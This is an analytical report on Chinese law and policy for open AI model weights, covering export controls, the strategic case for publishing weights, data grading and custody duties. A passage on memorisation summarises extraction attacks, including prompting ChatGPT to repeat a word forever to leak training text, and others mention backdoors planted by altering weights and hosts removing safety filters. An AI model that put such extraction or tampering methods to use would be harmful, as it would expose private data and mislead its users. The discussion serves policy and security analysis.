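It is hard to decide which models to restrict, because finding vulnerabilities is part of ordinary programming and any strong coding model can do it to some extent. Read literally, Huang's second test would bar most of the leading open models that Chinese companies have already released. A workable list would need a threshold, such as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended software without expert help, and a reliable way to measure it. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, warns that without reliable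 measurements some models will be misjudged, and that a dangerous model that passes a badly designed test will spread worldwide. That error would be permanent, which is a reason to set the threshold low, but a low threshold would block many harmless models.

DeepSeek compares each new model with those already available instead of setting an absolute threshold. If a new model is weaker in a given risk area than the strongest open model, the company can publish it under its standard procedure, on the reasonable assumption that it adds little to what attackers already have. But each stronger release raises the baseline. Once one company has published a model that is good at cyberattacks, others can publish slightly weaker ones without further analysis, and the method doesn't require anyone to check whether the first release was a mistake.

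None of these proposals is law. Cheung and Wang write that Beijing is "converging" on tiered governance, but their concession that it remains a conversation among legal scholars and in Party media is more accurate. The court that hosted the roundtable decides intellectual property cases and has no power to create a licensing system for models. In late July, the CCTV-affiliated account Yuyuan Tantian explained the idea to a wider audience. Some companies have begun to stage their releases. The October 2026 draft would ban exports of certain malicious-code technology, the kind of narrow, danger-based rule that Huang has in mind.

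### Can only a few actors run the largest models?

Webster infers from the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not consider it an unacceptable risk to distribute these models openly. A senior engineer at Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, gave Cheung and Wang one possible reason. The engineer said that most people lack the computing power to run the most advanced models on a scale that would threaten China's national security, and that the one actor with enough, the United States, already has stronger models.

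The first half of this argument is right about mass use. Scientific American reported that Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and stopped accepting new subscriptions three days later because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. If the developer could not serve everyone who wanted the model, a criminal group could hardly run millions of copies.

However, an attacker may need only one copy. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has 1,128 gigabytes of fast memory, enough for a 700-gigabyte weight file and the model's working data. In 2025, cloud companies rented out such servers for tens of dollars an hour. A model several times larger would need several servers, which most hobbyists couldn't afford but a ransomware gang or a hostile state easily could. Someone looking for help with a pathogen might ask a few hundred questions, which one server could answer in a day.

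An attacker could also do without the hardware. Once the weights are public, other organisations can host and modify the model, and some may apply weaker filters than the original developer or none. Developers can also use a large model to train smaller ones that keep part of its ability and run on ordinary computers.

Scale matters more for cyberattacks. Attacking thousands of targets at once would require running many copies of the model for long periods, and the chip shortage limits that. The engineer's argument is therefore fairly strong for mass automated hacking, weaker for a single carefully chosen intrusion, and weakest for biological and chemical weapons.

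The point about the United States holds only if the threat is the American government, which gains little from a Chinese model that is worse than those it already has. Criminals and terrorists can use the strongest American models only through hosted access, where the provider can monitor them, so a new open release can considerably improve on the best model they can use without supervision. The engineer also works for a company that publishes its weights, and was speaking about the models of July 2026. The weights of those models will still be in circulation when the hardware to run them is cheaper.

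## The view that weights should be published as national strategy

Many Chinese officials, scholars and executives argue that China gains from publishing weights, a stronger claim than the Zhipu engineer's argument that publishing them does little harm. Their public case is about fairness. China Daily's *AI development should be innovative, inclusive and cooperative, not zero-sum* (2026) accused closed developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic of locking the benefits of AI "within a handful of enterprises". Elsewhere, scholars and developers give more practical and more persuasive reasons.

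Openness is also official policy. In its "AI+" plan, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), the State Council described AI as an international public good and promised to support communities that share models, tools and datasets. It also encouraged universities to count open-source work towards course credit and staff evaluations. The plan offers incentives but does not order any company to publish its weights.

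The legal scholars Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei give the fullest academic defence of publishing weights as national strategy. In *From Open-Source Code to Open Weights* (2026), they argue that Chinese developers open their weights to spread Chinese technology, protect national security and sovereignty, and take advantage of legal rules.

### Computing power and chips

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's computing power and was two years behind as a result, according to Cheung and Wang. They add that America's four biggest technology firms put at least $350 billion into AI in 2025, compared with less than $40 billion from their Chinese equivalents.

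A developer needs computing power both to train a model and to run it for users, and publishing the weights helps mainly with running it. A foreign company that downloads a model runs it on its own chips, so the Chinese developer gains a user at almost no cost. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* makes this point about Moonshot, which had too few chips to serve its own subscribers. Outside engineers also adapt the model to new languages and find faster ways to run it. If they publish their work, the developer can use it in the next version. Zhang and Xu call this "intellectual spillover" and see it as a way to offset the American blockade on chips.

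Openness helps Chinese developers reach more users than they could serve themselves, but it helps them much less in training better models. Downloads don't add chips to DeepSeek's data centres, and a large training run still needs thousands of chips working together. American companies can also read the published improvements, and they have more chips to try them on. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, said in January 2026 that the gap between Chinese and American models might not have narrowed at all.

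The second argument is that publishing weights helps Chinese chipmakers compete with Nvidia. Part of Nvidia's advantage is CUDA, the software that most AI programmers use to run their work on its chips. Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers have to write their own low-level programs for a model's calculations, and they can make these programs much faster if they know the model's exact structure and can test it. When a popular model is open, they can all tune their programs to it.

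DeepSeek has encouraged this. Sharma recounts that in August 2025 it released a model in an unusual data format that it said was meant for the next generation of Chinese chips. Eight Chinese chipmakers had its latest model running on their hardware the day it was released in spring 2026. The "AI+" plan supports the same goal by calling for both AI chips and the software to go with them. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) had already found high-performing open models running in China on chips from Huawei and Cambricon.

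The same-day support suggests that chipmakers did not strictly need publication to support the model, because they had presumably received the weights or detailed specifications beforehand. A developer could give Huawei a private copy and keep the model closed. Publication adds customers, since anyone who buys a Huawei chip can immediately run a well-known model on it. But the benefit is still limited, as Sharma notes that moving a Chinese model to American chips takes only days, so users are not yet tied to Chinese hardware. Liang also told investors that production capacity remained a constraint, and that it takes four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's.

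### Influence and trust abroad

Zhang expects countries that adopt Chinese models to "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms" that come with them, and calls this "using technology to carry rules". A government that builds its services on Alibaba's Qwen models, for example, would train its staff on Qwen's tools and might adopt Chinese methods for testing models. It would then have a reason to support those methods when countries negotiate international standards.

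China has created an institution that could help. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). Its main functions include harmonising technical standards and supporting an open-source ecosystem (RCC, *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established*, 2026). The next day, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026).

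The NDRC and other departments published an action plan the same day. Xinhua's *AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan Released* (2026) lists open-source sharing among the plan's eight initiatives. The plan does not name the new organisation, but Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China’s Global South AI push* (2026) calls the plan "unmistakably the new body's to-do list".

Kendra Schaefer of Trivium wrote in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that the popularity of Chinese open models gives Beijing a rare chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. She added that China's earlier attempts to found technology governance bodies had not been very successful, and said she would wait for a broader range of members. Five more countries, including Vietnam and Togo, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu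 Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

Publishing weights creates little dependence, because a downloaded model keeps working whatever its developer does. Developers of Southeast Asia's main regional models deliberately build on a mix of American and Chinese base models. Sharma argues that dependence comes from the chips, cloud services and training around a model, and from needing the next release. If she is right, Beijing would gain most by publishing regularly, and would lose influence if it stopped.

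American law has helped these models spread. The US government can block chip sales to China, but Cheung and Wang write that it has no legal tool for controlling weights. The one rule it drafted to control them, in January 2025, exempted published models and was withdrawn before it took effect. Zhang and Xu conclude that American regulators will find it hard to stop Chinese models from spreading worldwide. This may change, since by July 2026 people in Washington were discussing a ban on open models from particular countries.

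The fourth argument is that publishing weights gets around foreign companies' distrust of Chinese providers. A foreign company that uses a Chinese model through hosted access has to send its documents to a Chinese provider, and many refuse. If it downloads the weights, it can keep the documents on its own machines. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, said that his company had to be open to enter the American market at all because "people just don't accept your API". This is the most convincing of the four arguments because it explains a decision that required the company to give something up. Zhipu had kept its flagship model closed in 2024 and changed course after seeing the attention DeepSeek won.

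Developers hope to earn the money back elsewhere. Alibaba uses Qwen to attract customers to its cloud business. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires large hosting companies to negotiate a separate agreement, and the company's revenue from paid API access has reportedly tripled since the model's release. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford study of Chinese open models, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) considered it too early to tell how profitable such strategies would be. In *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026) add another motive, that free models undermine the revenue of American labs.

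### Security through possession

Supporters of open weights also argue that security doesn't require secrecy. Zhang and Xu describe a Chinese institution that depends on a foreign closed model. The institution's data leaves the country, nobody in China can inspect the system, and the provider can cut off service at any time. Switching to a closed Chinese model solves the first two problems, but the provider can still cut off service. An institution with its own copy of the weights has none of these problems.

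Having the weights matters most to government, finance and the military. They can install the model on computers with no internet connection, test it and train it further on classified documents that they could never send to an outside provider. At the May 2026 court roundtable, Gu Lingyun warned that nobody can recall published weights and also described open weights as "digital infrastructure carrying implications for sovereignty". Local governments have already acted on part of this reasoning. Meinhardt and colleagues cite a March 2025 report that at least 72 local agencies had integrated localised versions of DeepSeek's models into their systems.

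This is a strong case for letting Chinese institutions hold weights, but a weaker one for publishing them. A ministry could also obtain a closed model's weights under contract and run them offline. Publication mainly makes this easier, because a county government doesn't have to negotiate with the developer, can find engineers who already know the model, and keeps its copy if the company fails. But it also lets foreign armies run the same weights offline. The argument also applies only to the original weights. A model trained further on classified documents may reproduce parts of them, so the agency could not safely publish its own version.

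### How widely developers use Chinese models

Most figures on adoption come from Hugging Face, an American website where developers share models. It counts downloads and derivatives, which are new models made by modifying existing ones. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) followed about 1,500 leading open language models and found that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in total downloads by August 2025. Hugging Face (2026) reported in the spring that Chinese models had accounted for 41% of downloads over the past year. Meinhardt and colleagues give 17.1% for the year to August 2025, and the difference is probably too large to be explained by growth alone.

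Alibaba itself claims higher figures, announcing in August 2026 that Qwen had more than 3 billion downloads and over 300,000 derivatives. Fortune (2026) reported that all the downloads came in the previous six months, but *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), from China's trade promotion council, CCPIT, describes a cumulative total across all platforms, including the Chinese site ModelScope. The Next Web's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* found that Hugging Face counted about half as many derivatives as Alibaba claimed.

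| Period | Measure on Hugging Face | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 to August 2025 | Share of all downloads | Chinese developers 17.1%, American developers 15.8% | Meinhardt and colleagues |
| September 2025 | Share of new derivatives | 63% based on Chinese models | Meinhardt and colleagues |
| November 2023 to March 2026 | Total downloads of leading open language models | Chinese models ahead by more than 400 million | Lambert and Brand |
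| Year to spring 2026 | Share of all downloads | Chinese models 41% | Hugging Face |
| 2026, to August | Downloads by developer or family | Qwen 2,045 million, Google 418 million, Meta 227 million | CCPIT |
| August 2026 | Derivatives of Qwen | 151,448 | The Next Web |

Download counts are a poor measure of use, because one automated system can download the same file many times and one company can serve thousands of people from a single copy. Models with fewer than 1 billion weights also account for 83% of all downloads to date, and no model released in 2026 is among the 25 most downloaded, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). The download figures show that developers around the world build on Chinese models, but not that many of them run the largest ones.

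Scientific papers are better evidence of deliberate choice. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that Chinese families made up 60.5% of open-weight use in papers that relied on a single model family.

### Disagreement inside Chinese companies

Some Chinese developers do not accept the case for openness. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba has published most of the Qwen family but held back Qwen 3 Max, which it sells through an API. Chinese media described a dispute inside the company in January 2026 between the technical team, which wanted to release weights in full, and managers, who put more emphasis on API revenue. Cheung and Wang think the dispute may have contributed to the departure of Zhou Jingren, the cloud division's chief technology officer. Baidu's chief executive was a prominent defender of closed models until the company released its Ernie 4.5 weights in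 June 2025.

Chinese developers could stop publishing weights for commercial reasons, without any new law. Schaefer notes that frontier models are becoming more expensive to train, which makes closed models more tempting as a source of revenue. Hsu goes further in *China’s AI Has a Winning Formula. America, Don’t Panic*, writing that China's generosity "was always temporary".

Calling the publication of weights a "national strategy" also overstates the state's role in starting it. Meinhardt and colleagues found that DeepSeek succeeded with little or no direct state support, and that the government had mostly helped open developers by creating favourable conditions. Shanghai's municipal government has since set targets for 2027 of 100 commercial open-source companies, at least 200 high-quality projects and more than 3 million open-source developers, in *上海市加强开源体系建设实施方案* (2025). The policy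 still depends on companies continuing to find openness worthwhile.

### What a law based on this view would contain

Even if Beijing mainly wanted developers to publish weights, its laws would still require them to protect unreleased weights from theft and all weights from tampering, since a backdoor in a popular model would spread to everyone who downloaded it. But the duty to keep weights confidential would end when the developer chose to publish them.

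Under this view, transfer controls would exempt public release or require only a quick filing, even for the strongest models. They could still restrict an exclusive sale to a foreign buyer, because such a sale would give one company an advantage without spreading Chinese technology more widely. Regulators would also avoid classifying ordinary weights as important data. That classification would require developers to undergo a security assessment before uploading weights to a foreign website, which would make regular publication slow and uncertain.

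Supporters disagree about publication controls. Fu, Jia and Peng (2026) argue in *人工智能开源的价值、风险与生态治理研究* that open-sourcing AI creates no "incremental risk" and that regulators should not supervise it separately, which would mean no special rules for open weights. Zhang Huibin supports tiered regulation, so the strategic case for openness is also compatible with a narrow ban on publishing exceptionally dangerous models.

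A licence that officials regularly refuse or delay for the best models would count clearly against this view. So would a rule that lets Chinese users download weights but gives foreigners only hosted access, which is what the asset view would suggest. Broad capability limits that kept most leading models from the public, in China as well as abroad, would point to the hazard view. An explicit exemption for open release would be good evidence that lawmakers want publication. A statute that does not mention weights is much weaker evidence, because its drafters may never have considered them.

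## Whether weights count as data, important data or core data

Article 3 of the Data Security Law, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2021), defines data as "any information record in electronic or other form". A weight file is an electronic record of numbers, so it almost certainly qualifies as data.

Chinese regulators already treat programs as data, so the weights those programs use probably count as data too. The national standard on grading data gives source code and chip layouts as examples of data, and Beijing's list of data that needs approval before export includes the source code of AI algorithms. Weights are arguably more like a machine than a record, since people run them and never read them, but Chinese regulators have not made that distinction elsewhere.

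The law defines "handling" just as broadly, to include storing, transmitting, providing and disclosing data. A developer therefore handles data when it saves a checkpoint, licenses weights to a customer or publishes them. The State Council's 2025 Regulations cover a slightly narrower class called network data. *Regulation on Network Data Security Management*, translated by Sabio (2024), defines this as electronic data handled and generated through networks. A model trained on thousands of connected chips fits that definition too. A copy on a drive in a safe may not, though the statute would still apply to it.

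### What the law requires for any weight file

Some duties apply to data of every grade. Article 27 of the Data Security Law requires a management system, staff training and technical protection. Article 29 requires a company to immediately fix any weakness it finds, and to notify users and report to the authorities after an incident. The 2025 Regulations add encryption, backups and access control, although most of the practical detail comes from the cybersecurity rules. A company that neglects these duties faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan. The fine can reach 2 million yuan, with a possible suspension of business, if the company refuses to correct the problem or causes serious consequences such as a large leak.

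These are all custody duties, but two other provisions could block a transfer of even the most ordinary weights.

Article 36 bars anyone from giving data stored in mainland China to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without Chinese approval. If an American judge in a copyright case ordered a Chinese developer to hand over unreleased weights for inspection, the developer would need that approval first. The fine for breaking this rule is up to 1 million yuan, or up to 5 million if the consequences are serious.

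Article 24 lets the state review any data handling that affects or may affect national security, and makes the decision final. Officials could presumably use it to stop the release of a dangerous model without first grading its weights. The rules for the investment review that ended the Manus deal are similarly broad and also allow no appeal. Under the 2025 Regulations, a company that fails to undergo a required review can be fined up to 10 million yuan in serious cases.

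Article 19 is the only article of the 2025 Regulations that deals specifically with generative AI. It requires providers to strengthen the security of their training data but does not mention models. The drafters evidently had AI companies in mind in 2024, so they may have regarded training data as the sensitive part. They may equally have assumed that the general duties already covered models.

### Who grades data

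China has no single national list of important data. Under Article 21, a national coordination mechanism organises the catalogues, and ministries and regional governments draw up detailed ones for their own fields. China Brief's *China's "Important Data" Regime Challenges Global Norms* describes how this works at the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which supervises most technology companies. Each company grades its own data and reports its important and core data to a local MIIT office. Each report covers the data's source, use and recipients, but not its contents. Local offices merge the reports and pass them up until the ministry has a national catalogue for its sector.

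An AI developer can't simply look up its weights in that catalogue. *Divergent approaches to the categorisation of 'important data' in China* (Bird, Li and Xu, 2024) notes that MIIT's rules on annual risk assessment came with neither a catalogue nor a definition of important data.

The main public guide is GB/T 43697-2024, a national standard that, like other "T" standards, is only recommended. Huld describes it in *China Releases Technical Standards Guiding the Classification of "Important" Data* as a general guide for companies and regulators. CISTEC, a Japanese trade control body, translated the relevant parts in *中国の推奨性国家標準《データ安全技術―データの分類と等級区分の規則》と重要データ識別ガイドラインについて* (2024). The standard grades data by the harm that would result if someone leaked, altered, destroyed or misused it. The lowest grade is "general data".

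| What the harm affects | Especially serious harm | Serious harm | General harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | Core data | Core data | Important data |
| Economic operation | Core data | Important data | General data |
| Social order | Core data | Important data | General data |
| Public interest | Core data | Important data | General data |
| Rights of an organisation or individual | General data | General data | General data |

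Under the bottom row, weights can be a valuable asset to their developer and still be general data. Their theft might destroy the developer's entire business, but they would stay in that grade if nobody else suffered. According to China Brief, Hong Yanqing, a law professor who helped draft many of China's data standards, argues that a data breach may harm the country and its people more than the company that held the data, so the state should grade data by whom it could affect.

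The top row is strict because serious harm to national security is enough to put data in the core grade. On a literal reading, the weights of a model that could help attackers seriously damage Chinese networks would be core data, even if the developer planned to publish them. Officials have not applied the table to open models in this way. The standard defines core data more narrowly, as important data with wide coverage, high precision, large scale or particular depth whose illegal use or sharing could directly affect political security. The authorities may also designate core data after their own evaluation.

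### What the higher grades would require

If an authority confirmed that a developer's weights were important data, the developer would have to:

- appoint a data security officer from its senior management, with relevant expertise and the right to report directly to the regulator;
- keep the weights on systems rated at level 3 or above under the MLPS, according to the law firm DLA Piper;
- assess the risks every year and send a report to the provincial authorities;
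- assess the risks again before giving the weights to anyone else, bind the recipient by contract or similar means and keep records for at least three years;
- report its plans for the weights to the authorities if a merger, split or bankruptcy might affect their security;
- pass a CAC security assessment before providing the weights to anyone abroad.

Under Article 28 of the Regulations, a company that handles the personal information of more than 10 million people, as some large developers do, must have the same kind of officer and make the same merger report, whatever the grade of its weights.

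A developer could meet these demands when licensing weights to a known customer in Singapore, but hardly when publishing them for anyone to download. The risk assessment before a transfer has to consider the recipient's integrity and whether the contract will constrain it, and an open release has thousands of unknown recipients. Once the CAC has approved an export, Article 38 of the Regulations also forbids the company from going beyond the purpose, method and scope it declared. A company can't guarantee those limits for a file that anyone may copy. Grading weights as important data would therefore restrict publication in practice, although no article bans it.

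Posting weights on a Chinese website would probably still count as exporting them if people abroad could download them. The government's 2026 guidelines on automotive data, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Issues Formal Guidelines on Cross-Border Transfers of Automotive Data*, treat data stored in China as exported if people abroad can access or download it. The guidelines bind only the car industry, but it would be odd for the same act to count as an export for a carmaker and not for an AI company. Letting people abroad use a hosted model doesn't give them the weights, but it could still be a problem if the model's answers reproduced graded training data.

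Under Article 46 of the Data Security Law, exporting important data without an assessment carries a fine of 100,000 to 1 million yuan. In serious cases the fine can reach 10 million yuan under the Chinese text, though DigiChina's English version omits this tier. Breaking the rules on core data in a way that endangers national sovereignty, security or development interests carries a fine of 2 million to 10 million yuan and can lead to prosecution. A company that spends hundreds of millions on training could afford any of these fines, so the authorities' power to suspend its business or revoke its licences is the greater threat.

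The rules for core data are mostly not public. Article 63 of the 2025 Regulations leaves its handling to separate state rules, and Beijing's *数据出境负面清单管理办法（试行）*, which governs the city's data export list, excludes core data from that list. Bird and colleagues add that MIIT examines companies' core data assessments within 20 working days and sends them to its central office. A developer whose weights were core data would learn its duties directly from officials and would probably not get permission to publish.

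### The rule that leaves most weights free to go

These definitions are so broad that a cautious company might treat nearly all its data as important and never export any of it. The CAC addressed this with a rule it proposed in September 2023 and adopted in March 2024. If no authority has notified a company or publicly announced that its data is important, the company does not need an export assessment for it as important data. The State Council later put this rule into Article 37 of the 2025 Regulations.

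This puts the burden of confirming the grade on the state. A developer that suspects its weights meet several of the national standard's criteria can still lawfully send them abroad without a CAC assessment, as long as no authority has confirmed their grade.

The exemption does not remove the need for an export licence if the weights are on the Catalogue, and it does not prevent a national security review. The company also still has to check whether its weights are important data, because Article 29 requires companies to identify and declare such data, and Article 37 is worded as if they have already done so. A developer that never checked is in a weaker position than one that declared its weights and heard nothing back.

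Developers have little reason to declare their weights as important data. DLA Piper warns that a "cascade of strict obligations" follows once a regulator agrees that data is important, and advises caution before any formal report. The fine for failing to declare starts at 50,000 yuan, while declaring could end a developer's ability to publish the weights. Companies will probably conclude that their weights are general data whenever they plausibly can.

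### Grading weights by their own value

An annex to the national standard lists 18 factors for identifying important data. The most relevant, factor f, covers data that relates to China's scientific and technological strength, affects its international competitiveness or relates to export-controlled items. Its examples include data that reflects major national achievements in innovation and data that describes how prohibited or restricted exports work or how to make them. It also lists source code, chip layouts, technical plans, "important parameters", experimental data and test reports.

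The weights of a leading model fit this description well, since they are parameters, embody a major technical achievement and affect how Chinese companies compete with American ones. However, "parameters" appears in a list with chip layouts and test reports, so it may mean technical settings, such as the temperature of a furnace. It is also unclear whether source code and parameters count on their own or only when they concern strategic or export-controlled technology. The narrower reading is much more plausible, since otherwise every software company in China would hold important data.

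Other factors fit the view that weights are a hazard. Factor h covers undisclosed attack methods and methods for making attack tools, and factor n includes data that someone could use to make biological weapons. A model that reliably produced such methods or data might qualify, though the drafters clearly had documents and datasets in mind. Factor q covers data that may affect the security of AI itself, but it is too vague to settle whether weights qualify.

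Data that matches a factor must also pass the harm test in the standard's main text. For national security, the test is whether a leak or misuse would directly cause at least general harm. Even then, the annex provides only that the data *may* be important. A leak can do little further harm once the weights are public, so this way of grading matters mainly for unreleased models.

### Whether a Catalogue listing settles the grade

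A listing in the export Catalogue would strengthen the case considerably, because factor f mentions export control. CISTEC's *中国の最近の輸出規制とその関連動向* (2024) interprets the standard as treating data on Catalogue technologies as important data, so that both export control law and the Data Security Law apply. Local rules support this interpretation. Tianjin's 2024 list includes data related to technologies under export control laws, and the grading annex to Beijing's measures gives data on Catalogue technologies as an example of important data.

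On that reading, if a model appeared on a final version of the October 2026 draft, its weights would be important data, at least until the developer published them. This would create a conflict, because an automatic licence for an open-source release would be of little use if the CAC then required a full security assessment of the same weights.

Beijing has already changed how it handles this kind of overlap. Beijing Municipal Government's *中国（北京）自由贸易试验区数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2024版）* (2024) listed data on Catalogue technologies, under its AI heading, as needing a CAC assessment. The next edition dropped the item, and a note now refers readers to the Export Control Law, the Foreign Trade Law and related rules for technology exports.

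The grading annex did not change in the same way, so the Chinese government seems to treat such data as important in storage and to let the trade authorities decide whether it may be exported. But the note does not expressly waive the CAC assessment, so a developer with a listed model would be wise to get the waiver in writing.

### What the free trade zone lists cover

Free trade zones may publish "negative lists" of data that needs an assessment or another procedure before export. Within the fields a list covers, companies can export all other data without these procedures. DLA Piper considers these lists the clearest guidance on what counts as important data, and thinks they may indicate national policy.

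Beijing's list matters most for AI because Moonshot and Zhipu are both headquartered there. The current version, Beijing Municipal Government's *中国（北京）自由贸易试验区、国家服务业扩大开放综合示范区数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2025 版）*, came out on 11 May 2026, although it is labelled the 2025 version. It extends the negative list system from the free trade zone to the whole city, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Cross-Border Data Transfer Negative List Measures Benefit Businesses Across Beijing* (2026).

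Two of its entries come close to mentioning model weights. Under "AI training data", the list requires an assessment for high-value sensitive data related to the industry's competitiveness. The examples include algorithm source code, test data and *jichu moxing shuju* (基础模型数据), or "foundation model data". This phrase could mean the data that makes up a foundation model, including its weights, or the data developers use to build one.

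The notes under that heading support the narrower meaning. They limit the heading to exports of text, speech and image training data, and define training data as the important data and personal information in the samples fed into a model. Weights are an output of training, not an input sample. But the drafting is inconsistent, because the list names source code, which isn't an input sample either.

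The narrower meaning is probably right, since a specific definition should count for more than an ambiguous example. Moonshot's conduct is consistent with this reading. The company published the weights of Kimi K3 eleven weeks after the new list came out, and nothing public suggests that it went through a CAC assessment first. This is modest evidence, because a company can apply for an assessment without announcing it.

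The entry for self-driving cars is much clearer. It covers "algorithm parameters", algorithm files and source code if they affect China's technological strength, international competitiveness, geographic information security or the industry's production safety. In a neural network that steers a car, the parameters are the weights. A Beijing company that wanted to send such weights to a foreign carmaker would have to seriously consider whether it needed an assessment.

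Lists elsewhere contain less about AI:

| Place | Entry closest to model weights | What happens on export |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, 2024 edition | "Foundation model data"; AI source code; data on Catalogue technologies | CAC assessment |
| Beijing, 2025 edition | "Foundation model data"; AI source code; algorithm parameters for self-driving | CAC assessment, with technology exports referred to trade law |
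| Tianjin, 2024 | Data related to technologies under export control laws | CAC assessment |
| Lingang area of Shanghai, 2024 | Software code from vehicle research and testing | Free to leave after a filing, unless it may affect key national technologies |
| Shanghai, 2025 edition | None; covers fields such as reinsurance and shipping | General rules, with technology exports referred to trade law |
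| Zhejiang | None; covers business e-commerce and clearing | General rules |

The Shanghai edition is CCPIT's *中国（上海）自由贸易试验区及临港新片区、国家服务业扩大开放综合试点地区（上海）数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2025版）*. Zhejiang's list contains no guidance on weights for DeepSeek or Alibaba, which both have their headquarters in the province, in Hangzhou.

The automotive guidelines are the most detailed catalogue for a single industry. Cheng (2026), in *China unveils new auto data transfer rules*, reports that they identify 27 categories and 51 types of important data. In *行稳致远：从《汽车数据出境安全指引》看汽车数据合规治理的系统化转向* (2026), lawyers at Han Kun explain that the industry needed them because the earlier categories were so broad that companies struggled to export data with little connection to national security, even for good business reasons. An AI catalogue that relied on phrases like "related to industry competitiveness" would make it similarly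 hard to export weights with little connection to national security.

The Beijing list explicitly includes the parameters of self-driving systems, which rely on maps and street images that China has long treated as sensitive, but its wording is ambiguous about general models. Regulators could easily have named language model weights if they wanted to keep those models in China. The omission is consistent with the view that the Chinese government wants developers to publish their weights, but it is almost as consistent with official indecision.

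### Grading weights by what they learned from

Weights might also inherit the grade of the data used to train them. The Data Security Law has no rule on this. The best argument for inheritance is that models memorise some of their training text, which someone with the weights can recover.

Researchers have shown this repeatedly. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted hundreds of passages word for word from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, including people's names and contact details. Carlini's team later estimated that GPT-J, a larger open model, had memorised at least 1% of its training text. Bigger models memorised more, and models were more likely to memorise passages that appeared many times in their training text. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues recovered more than 10,000 training passages from ChatGPT for about US$200,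 partly by instructing it to repeat one word forever. The training OpenAI had used to make ChatGPT behave differently from a raw model had hidden the memorised text without removing it. TC260 warns of the same kind of leak in its latest framework.

Most of the training text cannot be stored in a model's weights. A model trained on 15 trillion word fragments, at roughly four bytes each, has processed about 60 terabytes of text. If its weights take up 700 gigabytes, they are about 1% of that size, so they can hold general patterns but not most of the exact wording.

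This protection disappears when the dataset is small. A company that trains an existing model repeatedly on a few gigabytes of its own records may end up with weights that can reproduce much of them. Specialised industrial models are therefore more likely to expose graded data than general chatbots trained on a thousand times as much text.

Chinese rule-makers can explicitly include derived data when they want to. Beijing's current list covers certain customs data "and its derived data". Its pharmaceutical section covers the results of mining databases that hold the medical records of more than 100,000 people, which could well describe a diagnostic model trained on them. The automotive section covers data from which someone could work out the location of sensitive sites. The AI section does not extend its coverage of training data to the trained model. The October 2026 draft has separate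 entries for models trained on core or important data, which would be less necessary if weights automatically took the grade of their training data.

Automatic inheritance would also produce absurd results, because one important document among trillions of words would make the whole model important data, even if nobody could extract the document. A more sensible test is whether someone with the weights could recover the graded information, or enough of it to cause the same harm. This test follows from the law's focus on the consequences of a leak, and a developer can apply it by trying to extract the data before release. The developer should test the raw weights, without the hosted version's filters.

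### Two models compared

Suppose a Beijing company trains a large language model entirely on public web pages and books. The training data is no strong reason to grade the weights above general data, because the text is already available to everyone. Combining a huge number of public facts could in theory reveal something sensitive, but this is a remote worry for ordinary web text. If the model is also mediocre, its own value is no reason for a higher grade either, so the weights are general data and the developer has only the basic custody duties.

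If the same model is among the best in the world, the developer could reasonably argue under factor f that the unreleased weights are important data. It may then have a duty to identify and declare them. Unless an authority confirms that classification, however, the data rules do not require an assessment before the developer uploads the weights to a foreign website. Any barrier to the upload would have to come from elsewhere, such as the export Catalogue or a national security review.

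Suppose a metals company further trains that published model on years of records from a rare earth smelter, and the authorities have notified the company that those records are important data. Beijing's grading annex lists rare earth production technology that only China has mastered as an example of important data.

Both arguments support a higher grade here. The records are few enough for the model to memorise many of them. Even if the model can't repeat any of them, a foreign competitor could ask it for the best temperature or chemical mix and get the know-how that the grade was meant to protect. The weights are also valuable in themselves because they contain the kind of process knowledge that factor f describes.

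The company would take a risk if it relied on Article 37 and argued that the authorities graded the records but never the weights. If someone can extract the records from the weights, sending the weights abroad also sends the records, which the authorities have already graded. The company should declare the weights as important data and assume they need an assessment before leaving China.

The original public model would keep its own grade. Developers can often store the results of further training in a small separate file, called an adapter, which changes how the original weights behave. If the metals company did this, the adapter would contain the sensitive knowledge and would have to stay in China, but the company's foreign offices could keep using the public weights without it.

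## What the Cybersecurity Law and the protection scheme require of those who store weights

The metals company must keep its adapter in China, but the data rules contain little detail on how to secure it. The Cybersecurity Law and the MLPS provide that detail, and they apply to a developer's computers whatever grade its weights have.

The law places its duties on "network operators", which Article 76 defines broadly. In CSET's translation, a network is any system of computers and related equipment that collects, stores, transmits, exchanges or processes information according to certain rules. Anyone who owns or manages a network, or provides network services, is an operator. A training cluster is therefore a network even if it has no internet connection. If a developer rents the cluster, both the developer and the cloud company are probably operators.

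Article 23 requires operators to prevent leaks, theft and tampering. An engineer might leak weights by leaving a folder of checkpoints open to the internet, and an intruder might steal them by copying the folder. Tampering is harder to notice because someone can plant a backdoor by altering a few weights while leaving every file in place.

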